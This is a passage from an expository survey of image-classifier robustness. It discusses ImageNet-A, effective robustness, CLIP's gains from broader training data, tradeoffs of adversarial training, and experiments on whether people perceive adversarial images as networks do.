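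A new ResNet-50 scored 2.17% on the finished set. A low score is expected, because the set contains only photographs that a very similar network had misclassified. For dragonflies, only about 11% of the photographs passed the first filter. The score therefore doesn't mean that the network misclassifies 98% of everyday photographs. Classifiers usually get at least 90% on ordinary ImageNet photographs from the same 200 categories.

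The filter also affects comparisons between models, since images selected because one generation of models fails on them may be much easier for the next. Taori and colleagues found that networks less accurate than ResNet-50 scored close to chance on ImageNet-A, while for better networks each extra point on ImageNet came with at least 8 more on ImageNet-A. They describe a similar case with Swag, a filtered language test on which the best model scored 59% and a human expert 85%. Two months later, BERT scored 86%.

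The pictures expose more than the quirks of ResNet-50, because other designs also did badly on them. A vision transformer, which uses no convolution, scored 28.2%. Common remedies did little or no good. Adversarial training lowered ResNet-50's score to 1.68%, and training on pictures repainted to weaken texture cues raised it by only 0.13 points. Ten times as much labelled training data raised it to 11.41%. ImageNet-A is therefore good evidence that networks of that period shared weaknesses on real photographs, but it doesn't show how often those weaknesses mattered.

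### Robustness beyond ordinary accuracy

A better classifier will usually do better on a harder test as well, which makes it difficult to tell whether a new training method has improved robustness. Taori and colleagues addressed this by comparing each network with ordinary ones that had the same score on the standard test. They define

effective robustness = accuracy on the shifted test − accuracy expected from the standard score

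Suppose we use the ImageNetV2 line above to predict accuracy. A network with 80% on ImageNet should then get 68.6% on ImageNetV2. If it gets 72%, its effective robustness is 3.4 points. If the line predicts 72% for a more accurate network and that network gets 72%, its effective robustness is zero.

A method can also raise this number while making a network worse, by lowering its standard accuracy more than its accuracy on the shifted test. The researchers therefore added a check called relative robustness, which is the change the method produces in a given network's accuracy on the shifted test. A useful method should improve both measures.

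Researchers evaluated 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions, including natural shifts such as ImageNetV2, ObjectNet and video frames, and synthetic ones such as image corruptions and adversarial attacks. Most methods designed to make networks robust gave little or no effective robustness on the natural shifts. Among models other than standard ImageNet classifiers, effective robustness to image corruptions correlated only weakly with effective robustness on ImageNetV2 (0.24), and effective robustness to adversarial attacks had almost no correlation with it (−0.05).

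A likely reason is that a network can learn to resist a specified change without learning to cope with others. Someone who trains a network on blurred pictures chooses the blur and applies it to familiar photographs. A new collection of real photographs differs in composition, lighting and the objects themselves, in ways nobody can list in advance. Taori and colleagues found some support for this. Accuracy on blurred or brightened pictures was one of the better predictors of performance on new datasets, but training on such pictures didn't produce much effective robustness there. Coping with blur may therefore be a sign of a good network, even if training on blur does little to improve one.

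Robustness carried over best where the natural change resembled the artificial one. Adversarial training teaches a network to ignore small changes, and neighbouring frames of a video differ only slightly. On one set of videos, adversarially trained networks had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points when scored on the nearby frame they did worst on. But adversarial training also made the networks less accurate overall. ResNet-50 models trained this way averaged 8.5 points lower accuracy on those worst frames than ResNet-50 models trained without it.

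The main exception was training on larger and more varied collections, but this didn't help reliably. A network trained on a billion Instagram pictures had an effective robustness of 1.5 points, while one trained on 300 million pictures at Google had −0.23. In the best case on ImageNetV2, extra data reduced the drop in accuracy from 8.6 to 7.5 points. When the researchers trained networks on smaller portions of ImageNet, with fewer pictures or fewer categories, accuracy fell but effective robustness stayed the same, so the number of pictures alone didn't seem to determine robustness.

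### CLIP and broader training data

A much larger improvement came in 2021 with CLIP, which Radford, Kim and colleagues at OpenAI described in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*. CLIP learned to match pictures from the internet with their captions. To classify a photograph, it compares the picture with phrases such as "a photo of a dog" and picks the closest, so it needs no training on ImageNet's labelled examples.

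The table compares CLIP with two other models. One is a ResNet-101 that had the same accuracy as CLIP on ImageNet. The other is a more recent model from Meta, of the same general kind as CLIP, which Bolya, Huang and colleagues presented in *Perception Encoder* (2025).

| Test | ResNet-101 | CLIP (2021) | Perception Encoder (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.2% | 76.2% | 85.4% |
| ImageNetV2 | 64.3% | 70.1% | 80.2% |
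| ObjectNet | 32.6% | 72.3% | 88.2% |
| ImageNet-A | 2.7% | 77.1% | 92.6% |

ResNet-101 and CLIP did equally well on ImageNet, so ordinary accuracy can't explain the differences further down the table. The gap on ImageNet-A is exaggerated, because the filter removed pictures that a model closely related to ResNet-101 could classify. ObjectNet had no such filter, and CLIP more than doubled ResNet-101's score there. By 2025, the best model in the table scored about 90% on ImageNet-A, roughly what Hendrycks and colleagues had estimated for people.

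CLIP differed from earlier classifiers in several ways, so researchers disagreed about what made it more robust. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training*, tested the size of the training set, its variety, the use of language and the training objective. They concluded that variety was the main cause and that the other factors contributed little or nothing. For example, adding the photographers' captions to ImageNet photographs during training didn't make the network more robust.

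This raised the possibility that CLIP did well only because its training data included pictures like those in the tests. In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) removed the most similar pictures from a large public collection, until the remaining ones were no closer to the tests than ImageNet's were, and retrained CLIP on the rest. It did worse on some tests, but its overall accuracy remained high. In a 2024 follow-up, *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, some of the same researchers trained CLIP only on natural photographs and tested it on drawings and other artistic versions of objects. They found that much of CLIP's usual success on those depended on having seen such styles in training. The two results are compatible if what a network learns from varied photographs carries over to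 other photographs better than to a new style.

Unusual angles remained difficult after CLIP. *Objaverse* (2022) rendered many 3D objects, each from 12 random orientations against a plain background. Models were far more likely to be right on at least one of an object's 12 pictures than on a single picture. A model can thus often name an object from one angle but not from another, although this comparison alone doesn't show that the failures came from the rarer angles.

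### Easy questions in 2026

Recent tests of the strongest systems use questions about pictures and text instead of requests for a single label. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, November 2026) introduced a test of 544 questions meant to be easy for people, such as how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 groups of four. Within a group, the names, the order of the clauses or the layout of the picture may change, but the skill required stays the same.

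The researchers asked each of 18 models every question six times. The five best models got 96% to 98% of single answers right. They averaged 86% on a stricter measure, the estimated chance of answering all four questions in a group correctly on four tries each, which requires 16 correct answers. Part of this drop is arithmetic. If a model had an independent 98% chance of being right each time, its chance of 16 correct answers would be

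0.98¹⁶ ≈ 72%

The top model, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 92.4%, well above this, because its errors weren't independent. It answered 97.9% of the questions correctly at least once in four tries and 97.5% correctly on all four, so it got nearly every question either always right or always wrong. In most of the groups where one of the 12 best models had any failure, it missed only one question and answered the other three correctly every time.

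Errors in visual perception caused 73% of the wrong answers. The most common errors were misjudging a position, direction or path in a picture (31%) and miscounting objects (23%). An AI model classified the errors, and a second model put the visual share at 72%. More reasoning helped little with visual tasks. Raising Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high increased its score on the strict measure by 42.4 points for mathematical and rule-following tasks but by only 3.1 for vision.

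Like ImageNet-A, the exam can't be used to estimate an everyday error rate, because Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one model in an earlier group had failed it. Most of the models in the final test came out after the questions were collected, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. The comparison with people is also limited. On one question from each group, people were right 90.8% of the time on a single try, less often than the best models on the full set. But the researchers had kept only questions that at least three out of four people solved, and they didn't test whether people were consistent across all four versions. People and models differed most clearly in which questions were hard for them. Across all the candidate questions, people did best on vision and worst on mathematical and rule-following tasks, and the models did the reverse.

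*HumanSightBench* (2026), also from November, found that models had consistent weaknesses on 2,876 visual questions that ordinary people can answer easily. It argues that researchers should establish what people can solve without regard to how models perform, which would avoid the problem with filtering. Models' remaining errors tend to concern how many objects there are, where they are, and which ones partly hide others. Neither set mainly tests whether models can name a familiar object from a strange angle.

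### The edge of the training space

Marcus argued that networks can fill in gaps within the range their training examples cover but can't generalise beyond it. This fits the overturned bus far better than it fits an invisible perturbation or the parking sign captioned as a refrigerator. For some of the misclassified poses, Alcorn and colleagues used a network's internal features to find the closest matches among all of the roughly 1,300 ImageNet training photographs of the same kind of object. None looked similar. People seldom photograph a garbage truck from underneath, so the network had little chance to learn what one looks like from there.

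Balls look much the same from every side, and Inception-v3 misclassified only 4% to 5% of random poses of three soccer balls. Its error rates were much higher for a volleyball (47%) and a table-tennis ball (48%), but its wrong answers were often reasonable, such as "golf ball". The soccer-ball results suggest that turning an object is not enough by itself to confuse the network.

A retraining experiment also fits the diagnosis. Alcorn and colleagues trained AlexNet on ImageNet plus pictures of their 30 objects in poses that Inception-v3 had misclassified. Its error rate on new poses of those objects fell from 99.67% to 6.7%, but on seven other objects from the same categories it fell only from 99.81% to 89.2%. The network had learned what one particular school bus looks like from below, but not school buses in general. The researchers suggest that the network may have used a shortcut, since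 the added pictures all had the same grey background and showed only 30 objects to tell apart.

Broader training then greatly expanded the range of views in which models could recognise objects. Heaven had attributed the failures on rotated objects to training on flat images, and reported Bengio's view that systems need to learn in richer environments that they can explore. CLIP was trained only on flat images and captions, yet it recognised most of the objects in ObjectNet. Marcus's diagnosis holds up well as a description of how ImageNet classifiers handled unfamiliar views in 2018, but poorly as a reason to think that deep learning would need some other technique to cope with such photographs.

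Marcus could reply that CLIP's training space is larger but that the same limit applies outside it. The trouble with artistic styles supports this reply. CLIP's success after the removal of similar photographs counts against its simplest version, in which "inside" means close to a particular training picture. Testing the idea on newer models would require saying beforehand which pictures lie outside the space, which is difficult when the training data include a large part of the internet. The errors in *Humanity's First Exam* are also hard to explain this way, because a model that answers three versions of a question correctly every time but always fails a fourth, which differs only in its details, has not obviously left its training space.

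## Whether curing one failure cures the others

Marcus's training-space explanation is hard to test because one can make almost any error fit it afterwards, and the same is true of other proposals for a single cause. Experiments on remedies are more informative. If invisible changes, conflicting textures and unfamiliar backgrounds all expose the same fault, training that cures one weakness should at least help with the others.

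### The case for a common cause

In their 2020 paper on shortcuts, Geirhos and colleagues propose shortcut learning as a unifying explanation for many of deep learning's failures. They compare it to Newton's account of the tides, the orbits of the planets and falling objects, which people had regarded as largely separate phenomena. The failure to recognize a cow on a beach fits this explanation easily. Adversarial examples fit less well, and they call these only "at least partly" a consequence of shortcut learning. They argue that a non-robust feature is a shortcut that people can't see.

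This thesis might mean only that the failures are of the same type, since in each case a network has learned a rule that works on familiar data and fails elsewhere. Each rule could then need its own remedy. Or it might mean that one underlying tendency produces all the failures, so that correcting it would reduce them all. The remedies that Geirhos and colleagues describe fit the first reading better. They note that researchers had reduced adversarial vulnerability and texture bias by changing the training data in ways that blocked specific shortcuts. Experiments that apply one remedy and measure several failures test the second reading.

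### Attacks and random noise

Some of the failures do seem to be linked. Nicolas Ford and colleagues, in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, argue that a classifier that sometimes errs in heavy random noise should also have errors very close to the original picture. For a linear classifier, the relation is exact:

distance to the nearest error = σ × z

Here σ is the typical size of the noise in each pixel value, and z is the number of standard deviations above the mean beyond which the area under a bell curve equals the observed error rate. For an error rate of 1%, z is about 2.33, so if σ is 0.1, the nearest error is about 0.23 from the original picture. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 values, so noise of that size moves it about 0.1 × √3,072 ≈ 5.54. The nearest error is therefore about 24 times closer to the original than a typical noisy picture is.

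Deep networks aren't linear, but when Ford and colleagues measured several of them, the closest errors they could find were mostly at about the distance the formula predicts. This is consistent with the earlier point that a network can fail under attack and still cope with ordinary noise. The noise in the formula is much larger than the attack, yet the network classifies 99% of the noisy pictures correctly.

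They also tested whether a remedy for one failure helps with others. The table shows accuracy on damaged CIFAR-10 pictures for three networks of the same general design, averaged over five strengths of damage.

| Kind of damage | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Training with random noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| All kinds | 76.3% | 80.9% | 81.2% |
| Speckle noise | 62.8% | 81.8% | 91.1% |
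| Glass blur | 51.1% | 80.2% | 79.6% |
| Fog | 90.4% | 72.7% | 71.5% |
| Contrast | 92.2% | 77.0% | 58.9% |

Adversarial training made the network much better at handling noise, and training with noise also gave some protection against attacks. But both remedies seriously hurt the network's performance on images with fog or altered contrast. One possible reason is that fog and low contrast shrink the differences between pixels, so a network that has learned to ignore small differences has less information to use.

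Although resistance to attacks and resistance to noise are usually linked, training against attacks can make a network worse at handling noise. In heavy noise, an adversarially trained network classified 78.2% of handwritten digits correctly, compared with 96.9% for an ordinary network. The adversarially trained network seems to have learned to round each pixel towards black or white, which removes small changes to a digit but doesn't help with large ones.

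Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, compared adversarial errors with ordinary test errors on an artificial visual task. With practically unlimited training data, a network's ordinary errors were mostly borderline cases that people would also find difficult. Adversarial errors occurred almost everywhere and were often obvious mistakes. When the researchers restricted the search to pictures the task could produce, 90% of the adversarial errors disappeared, and training with random noise had a similar effect. The remaining errors looked like ordinary borderline cases. This suggests that most adversarial errors on this task involved pictures just outside the range of real data, which random noise also produces.

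### Attacks and texture

Adversarial training also changes which cues a network uses. In *Interpreting Adversarially Trained Convolutional Neural Networks*, Zhang and Zhu (2019) repainted test photographs to disturb their texture. On Tiny ImageNet, a collection of small pictures in 200 categories, an ordinary network still correctly classified 7% of the pictures it had classified correctly before the repainting, while adversarially trained networks managed between 15% and 21%. On Caltech-256, which has larger pictures, the improvement was smaller, from 17% to between 20% and 23%.

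Adversarial training lowers accuracy on ordinary pictures, so Zhang and Zhu also tested an ordinary network that they had undertrained to about the same accuracy. It kept only 7% and 10% of its correct answers on the two collections, so lower accuracy doesn't explain the improvement. When the researchers instead cut pictures into tiles and shuffled them, which destroys shape, the adversarially trained networks generally lost more accuracy than the ordinary one.

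Another of their tests suggests why the two weaknesses are connected. They filtered the Caltech-256 pictures to keep either the coarse pattern of light and dark or the fine detail. With only the coarse pattern, an adversarially trained network kept 71.1% of its correct answers and an ordinary one kept 15.8%. With only the fine detail, the adversarially trained network kept 3.6% and the ordinary one 16.5%. Fur and skin consist largely of fine detail, and many of the patterns that a tiny change can reverse may too. A network that learns to ignore fine detail would rely less on both, without necessarily grasping shape any better.

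Evidence from inside the networks is consistent with this. *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs* (2020) reports that adversarial training made networks more shape-biased, yet their individual units detected simple, low-level features and were not strongly tuned to either shape or texture. Zhang and Zhu's networks also had no advantage on pictures faded towards grey, much like the networks that did badly in fog. When Zhang and Zhu trained a network against attacks that bend the picture instead of altering its pixel values, it resisted small pixel changes about as poorly as an ordinary network. The effects of adversarial training may therefore depend heavily on the kind of attack used.

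### More shape, but not more robustness

In a 2018 study of texture bias, Geirhos and colleagues found that networks trained on repainted photographs relied more on shape and coped better with many kinds of image damage they had never been trained on. The researchers described networks with a higher shape bias as "inherently more robust". But repainting both makes texture useless as a cue and makes the training pictures far more varied.

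Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021), in *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?*, separated these effects. They trained a small ResNet on 20 ImageNet categories and added different kinds of extra pictures. These included edge maps (black-and-white drawings of a photograph's contours, with no texture), repainted edge maps, and blends of repainted edge maps with the original photographs. All the networks scored about 87% on ordinary pictures. The table shows how many of 100 composites, like the cat with elephant skin, each network named by shape and how many by texture, along with its average accuracy on damaged photographs.

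| Extra training pictures | Named by shape | Named by texture | Accuracy on damaged pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 39 | 64.7% |
| Repainted photographs | 34 | 2 | 77.6% |
| Edge maps | 46 | 15 | 62.0% |
| Repainted edge maps | 55 | 6 | 71.8% |
| Edge maps, then repainted photographs | 62 | 5 | 71.6% |
| Repainted edge maps blended with photographs | 22 | 13 | 79.0% |

Mummadi and colleagues found that training on edge maps quadrupled the number of shape answers but slightly lowered accuracy on damaged pictures. Among the networks trained on extra pictures, the most robust gave the fewest shape answers. They conclude that varied styles cause the robustness and that shape bias is a by-product. Their main experiment used few categories, but they extended the findings to 200 categories and to larger networks. *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (2024) likewise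 points out that a method can increase shape bias without improving robustness to damage.

The same study found that an ordinary network already computes features that survive damage to a picture. The researchers kept the network's filters fixed and used blurred pictures to retrain only the settings that rescale and shift the filters' outputs. Accuracy on blurred pictures rose from 43.0% to 77.3%. Doing the same with repainted pictures doubled the number of answers based on shape. As with the waterbirds, the network had useful features but gave them too little weight.

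### How resisting attacks can increase reliance on backgrounds

Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022) showed in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* why adversarial training can make a network rely more on backgrounds. If adversarial examples and spurious cues were symptoms of one tendency, this training should make the network rely on backgrounds less.

Suppose that the label is +1 or −1 and that a classifier has two features to use. The core feature always equals the label. The spurious feature also equals the label in the training data, but might not elsewhere. The classifier computes

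score = a × core + b × spurious

and answers with the sign of the score. If a and b are positive and add up to 1, the score equals the label for every training example, however the weight is divided.

Now let an attacker change the features, with a limit ε on the Euclidean length of the change. This is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, like the straight-line distance between two points. The furthest the attacker can move the score is

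ε × √(a² + b²)

An attack of size ε can shift the classifier's score by up to ε when all the weight is on the core feature. When the weight is divided equally between the core feature and the spurious one, the maximum shift is ε × √(¼ + ¼) ≈ 0.71ε, or 29% less, because the attacker has to spread a limited budget over two features. Adversarial training favors weights that resist attack, so it pushes the classifier to use the spurious feature.

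The result is different if the limit applies to the largest single change, as in most of the attacks described earlier. The attacker can then change both features by the full ε, and the score moves by

ε × (a + b) = ε

regardless of how the weight is divided, so the spurious feature gives no protection. There is an exception when that feature has a larger scale. If it takes the values +3 and −3, a weight of ⅓ is enough to reproduce the label, and the attacker can move the score by only ε/3. The most resistant classifier would then ignore the core feature altogether.

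The protection lowers accuracy once the correlation breaks. If the spurious feature in the first example takes the opposite sign from the label, the equally weighted classifier's score is ½ − ½ = 0, so its prediction is no better than chance. A classifier that used only the core feature would still be right every time.

Moayeri and colleagues proved a more general result for linear regression, assuming that the core and spurious features are separate parts of the input. To test whether real networks behave this way, they compared twenty adversarially trained ImageNet networks, ten for each type of limit, with ordinary networks of the same two designs.

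They first used the test in which Xiao and colleagues pasted objects onto new backgrounds, either of the right kind or chosen at random. Nine of the ten networks trained with a Euclidean limit lost more accuracy than the ordinary networks when the background became random, but only five of the ten trained with a limit on the largest change did. The most strongly trained ResNet-50 with a Euclidean limit lost 18.9% of its accuracy, compared with 9.7% for the ordinary one. For Waterbirds, they retrained only the last layer of each network. All ten networks with a Euclidean limit, and six of the other ten, had a larger accuracy gap between birds on matching and mismatched backgrounds than the ordinary network did.

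The networks given Euclidean training relied on backgrounds more consistently than those trained with a limit on the largest change, as the theory predicts. Xiao and colleagues had found that less accurate networks lose more when the background changes, but lower accuracy can't easily explain this difference because the two groups were about equally inaccurate. The strongest Euclidean training reduced ResNet-50's score on ordinary ImageNet from 75.8% to 56.1%, and the strongest version of the other training reduced it to 54.5%.

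The evidence from ObjectNet is weaker. Adversarially trained networks kept a smaller share of their ImageNet accuracy on its photographs than ordinary networks did, whereas the share was roughly constant on artificially damaged ImageNet pictures. Moayeri and colleagues attribute this to ObjectNet's unusual backgrounds. But ObjectNet also changes the viewpoint, and the share can fall just because a network is less accurate on ImageNet to begin with. On the line Recht and colleagues fitted for ImageNetV2, an ordinary network with 80% accuracy on ImageNet keeps 86% of it on ImageNetV2, and one with 60% keeps 77%.

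The researchers also ran the experiment in reverse, adding a spurious cue and measuring resistance to attack. They tinted CIFAR-10 pictures so that five categories were usually slightly red and the other five usually slightly green, then trained networks in the ordinary way. Networks trained with a more reliable tint were more accurate under attack, as long as the test pictures had the same tint. So a cue that would be useless or harmful on untinted photographs made the networks harder to fool. Moayeri and colleagues accept that some spurious cues may instead make a network more vulnerable.

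Their theory doesn't explain why some networks trained with a limit on the largest change relied on backgrounds less than ordinary ones. *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (Wang, Pan and Wang, 2026) offers a possible reason. In its mathematical model, such training shifts a classifier towards the core feature if the spurious cue is only moderately reliable. If the cue is very reliable, the shift occurs only when the core feature is easy to learn. Experiments on artificial data confirmed this, but the theory covers only linear classifiers. Whether adversarial training increases reliance on a spurious cue therefore seems to depend on the type of limit and on the data.

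### Robust CLIP on unaltered photographs

Taori and colleagues found that resistance to attacks was almost unrelated to effective robustness on ImageNetV2. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks*, an April 2026 audit by Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues, raises the same problem for vision-language models. It covered 22 models, including standard versions of CLIP and six "robust CLIP" models, which are versions trained further on attacked pictures.

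Robust CLIP did about as well as standard CLIP on ordinary ImageNet photographs but worse on ImageNet-A, where it scored 34.17%. It also did worse, scoring 31.6%, on 1,000 photographs of objects with misleading words attached, like the apple that a system classified as an iPod. Training the models to resist faint changes to an image had not made them ignore large, legible writing. The audit compared families of models, so differences in size or original training may account for part of the gap.

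Standard CLIP had serious weaknesses too, scoring only 38.25% on animal pictures the researchers generated from prompts designed to cause errors, such as one for green dogs stretching on a foggy day. SigLIP2, a newer relative of CLIP, did best overall. Jia and colleagues suggest that more varied training data may be the reason, but SigLIP2 also differs in how it was trained, and the audit doesn't separate the two effects.

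### Which remedies carry over

Researchers have tested remedies for spurious cues against fewer of the other failures. When Kirichenko and colleagues retrained the last layer of an ImageNet network, its shape bias rose, which is modest evidence that the remedy carries over. But the survey *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (2024) cites research in which reducing reliance on one shortcut increased reliance on others. If that is common, even two shortcuts in the same network may not respond to the same remedy.

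The table combines these results with those from earlier experiments. "Unknown" means that none of them gives a clear answer.

| Remedy | Small changes found by search | Noise, blur and other damage | Texture bias | Spurious cues | Natural distribution shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | Helped | Mixed: better in noise, worse in fog | Helped | Mixed: often harmed with a Euclidean limit | Mostly harmed |
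| Training with random noise | Helped somewhat | Mixed: better in noise, worse in fog | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Training on repainted photographs | Unknown | Helped | Helped | Unknown | Almost no effect on ImageNet-A |
| Training on edge maps | Unknown | Mixed | Helped | Unknown | Unknown |
| Retraining the last layer on balanced pictures | Unknown | Unknown | Helped somewhat | Mixed: helped with birds, less clear with skin lesions | Unknown |
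| Broader training data, as in CLIP | Unknown | Unknown | Helped | Helped | Helped |

Adversarial fragility is linked to errors on images with random noise and to texture bias, probably because fragility and texture bias both involve fine detail. But reducing fragility through adversarial training can increase reliance on backgrounds, and it seldom reduces errors on new photographs. Similarly, using edge maps changed texture bias without improving robustness to image damage.

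Broader training data coincided with improvements in three columns, which is the best remaining evidence for a shared cause. But CLIP was trained on such data and was still vulnerable to attacks, which is why researchers built the robust versions.

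## Which failures are evidence of missing understanding

A failure can be evidence of missing understanding even if it shares no cause with the others, so each kind needs its own assessment. The four critiques of 2018 and 2019 don't spell out how they get from an error to a lack of understanding, but most of what they argue fits this pattern:

1. The system gave a wrong answer for a particular input.
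2. Anyone who understood the concept would have answered correctly under the same conditions.
3. Therefore, the system doesn't understand the concept.
4. Other systems built by the same method share the fault.
5. Therefore, the method doesn't produce understanding.

The errors themselves are mostly beyond dispute, but the claim that nobody who understood the concept would make them is too strong, because people who understand multiplication sometimes get 7 × 8 wrong. A critic needs to show that the error came from a rule that someone who understood the concept would not use, so it matters whether the error reveals the rule. It also matters whether the error arose unprovoked. If researchers had to search for an input that caused it, the rule might still work almost everywhere, and a fair comparison would require testing a person on inputs designed to fool that person. Finally, a critic cannot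 generalize from one system to the whole method if different training removes the fault.

| Kind of failure | Does the error reveal the rule? | Does it arise without a search? | Do people make it too? | Does different training help? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small changes found by search | No | No | Slightly, when rushed or made to choose | Partly |
| Texture chosen over shape | Partly: it shows how the network weighs two cues | Yes, but only in artificial pictures | Rarely | Yes |
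| Spurious cues | Yes, if a control changes only the cue | Yes | Less often | Yes, in most tests |
| Distractor sentences | Yes, with suitable controls | Yes, though someone has to add the sentence | Seldom | Yes, though some harm remains |
| Familiar objects in unfamiliar views | Partly: it shows where the rule stops working | Yes, though the views are rare | Not tested on the same poses | Yes |
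| New photographs from the same source | No | Yes | No more than on the old ones | Slightly |

Critics' strongest evidence comes from the reading tests. BERT treated "The judge called the lawyer" as implying "The lawyer called the judge", and control tests showed that the error came from a rule about shared words. Knowing who called whom is part of understanding the sentence, so a program that relies on that rule has not understood it. Reliance on spurious cues is nearly as strong evidence, although people use context too. According to Geirhos and colleagues, people recognise objects faster in their usual surroundings, but missing context affects their answers much less than it affects a network's.

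Failures on unfamiliar views make it hard to treat understanding as all or nothing. A network that recognises upright buses in thousands of new photographs, but not overturned buses, can apply the concept of a bus within a limited range. If understanding means applying a concept across varied situations, it comes in degrees, and failing to recognise an overturned bus is evidence that the network's concept is narrow rather than absent.

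### The turtle and the rifle

Marcus's claim that no healthy human being would mistake a turtle for a rifle applies the premise about what anyone who understood would do. Researchers have since tested how people respond to pictures designed to fool networks. Goodfellow argued in 2015 that the effect doesn't carry over to people, but a 2018 study he co-wrote suggests that it sometimes does.

In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018), Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues searched for image changes that fooled ten ImageNet networks at once, hoping these would also affect people. They could not search directly for changes that fool people, because nobody can calculate how each pixel affects a person's answer. To make the changes more likely to affect people, they gave the networks a first layer that imitated the eye, which sees sharply only at the centre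 of its gaze.

Thirty-eight people saw pictures for about a fifteenth of a second each, followed by a flickering pattern, and pressed one of two buttons, such as "cat" or "dog". The changes to the pictures moved pixel values by up to 32 on a 0 to 255 scale, so they were visible, but a viewer with plenty of time would usually still name the original animal. For comparison, the researchers added the same changes upside down, which kept the amount of clutter the same but changed the answers of two other networks on fewer than 1.5% of the pictures.

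People made more mistakes when the changes to a picture were the right way up than when they were upside down. For cats and dogs, 22 of 35 people were less accurate with the upright version. In another test, people had to choose between two wrong answers. For example, they might see an aeroplane altered to make networks more likely to answer "dog", and have to choose between "cat" and "dog". They chose the intended animal more than half the time, so the changes did more than make the picture harder to recognise.

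The effect on people was small. Their accuracy fell by less than 10%, whereas the attacks succeeded against the two further networks 57% to 89% of the time. Elsayed and colleagues offer two explanations for why people with more time were generally not fooled. The brain's feedback connections, which those networks lacked, might make people more robust, or people might be just as vulnerable to other changes that a search on such networks would not find.

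A later study, *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023), removed the time limit. In three experiments with almost 400 people each, participants saw two nearly identical versions of a photograph. In one experiment, the researchers had altered one version to look more like a cat to a network and the other to look more like a truck. They asked participants which version was more cat-like, even when the photograph showed something else, such as an omelette.

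When pixel values changed by at most 2 on the scale of 0 to 255, people chose the version the network favoured 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A second network, not used to design the changes, chose that version 85.3% of the time. People's bias grew with the size of the change, but averaged only about 4 to 6 percentage points above chance. It was still consistent across categories. Reversing the question also reversed people's preferences, so they weren't simply choosing the more distorted picture.

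This means that people respond slightly to some of the same patterns as networks. They don't necessarily make the same mistakes, since they made few errors when asked to name a single altered picture. Some of the effect with larger changes may have arisen because the changes covered details that help to tell cats from dogs. When Veerabadran and colleagues repeated the cat-and-dog test without a time limit, people still got 13.5% of the altered pictures wrong, against 8.9% in the comparison condition.

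### Guessing what the network answered

In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2018) told people that a machine had given surprising answers to some pictures and asked them to guess the answers. The pictures included patterns from the evolutionary search that produced the striped "school bus". They also included 3D objects, among them turtles, from the researchers whose turtle a network labelled a rifle.

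Zhou and Firestone mostly reported how many participants did better than chance. In *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) reanalysed the data and calculated how often the average participant agreed with the network, which gives a very different impression.

| Pictures | Options | Participants above chance | Average agreement | Expected from guessing |
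|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patterns from the evolutionary search | 2 labels | 98% | 74.2% | 50% |
| The same patterns | 48 labels | 88% | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| Patterns like television static | 8 pictures | 81% | 29.0% | 12.5% |
| Altered handwritten digits | 9 digits | 89% | 16.0% | 11.1% |
| Photographs with a small visible patch | 2 labels | 87% | 73.5% | 50% |
| 3D objects with altered surfaces | 2 labels | 83% | 59.6% | 50% |

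In the test with 48 labels, a participant who matched the network on 2 of the 48 pictures counted as above chance, as did half of those who matched it on exactly one. Someone choosing blindfolded would have a 26.4% chance of at least two matches and a 37.2% chance of exactly one, so the measure would give

26.4% + ½ × 37.2% ≈ 45%

for a group of blindfolded people. The real figure of 88% is well above that, but nobody in either version of the test agreed with the network on half the pictures.

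Dujmović and colleagues then changed the incorrect labels that people could choose from. A network had labelled one pattern, a glowing orange curve, "volcano", and people might easily match that label when the alternatives are unrelated objects. The new alternatives were "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp", which can also contain such a curve. Across ten patterns, people agreed with the network 49.8% of the time with random alternatives but only 28.5% with competing ones, when guessing would give 25%. The network had been more than 99% confident with all 1,000 ImageNet labels available. People seem to have used colour or curvature to rule out unlikely answers, while the pattern alone was enough to determine the network's answer.

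In a further experiment, Dujmović and colleagues used a standard attack to make static-like pictures, and people's agreement with the networks fell to chance. Even when ten networks agreed on a pattern more than 90% of the time, a randomly chosen person agreed with a randomly chosen network only about 10% of the time. This undermines the idea that patterns which fool many networks must also make sense to people. The published version of *Humans can decipher adversarial images* concludes only that this challenge to human-machine similarity "may not be as simple as it appears".

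Marcus's claim about the turtle still holds, because the experiment did not show people mistaking a turtle for a rifle. Participants who saw the altered objects were guessing what a machine had answered, and they chose its label over a random one only about 60% of the time.

The claim is weaker as a premise, however, because the comparison is uneven. Researchers designed the turtle's shell by searching for patterns that fool a network, and nobody has run an equally direct search on a person. According to Veerabadran and colleagues, Yuan and others came closer by training a network to match the responses of face-selective neurons in macaques, then using it to alter pictures. Both monkeys and people responded as the network predicted, although the alterations were easy to see. We know much less about how people would cope with patterns designed to fool people than about how they resist patterns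 designed for machines.

### When the test hides what a system knows

The psychologist Chaz Firestone, one of the researchers behind the guessing experiments, argues more broadly against reading too much into machine errors, because a system may know more than its behaviour shows (*Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, 2020). Babies, for example, drop their toys as if they didn't know that unsupported objects fall. But when psychologists show them an object that seems to float, they stare at it longer than at one resting on a surface. They apparently know something about gravity but lack the motor control to act on it.

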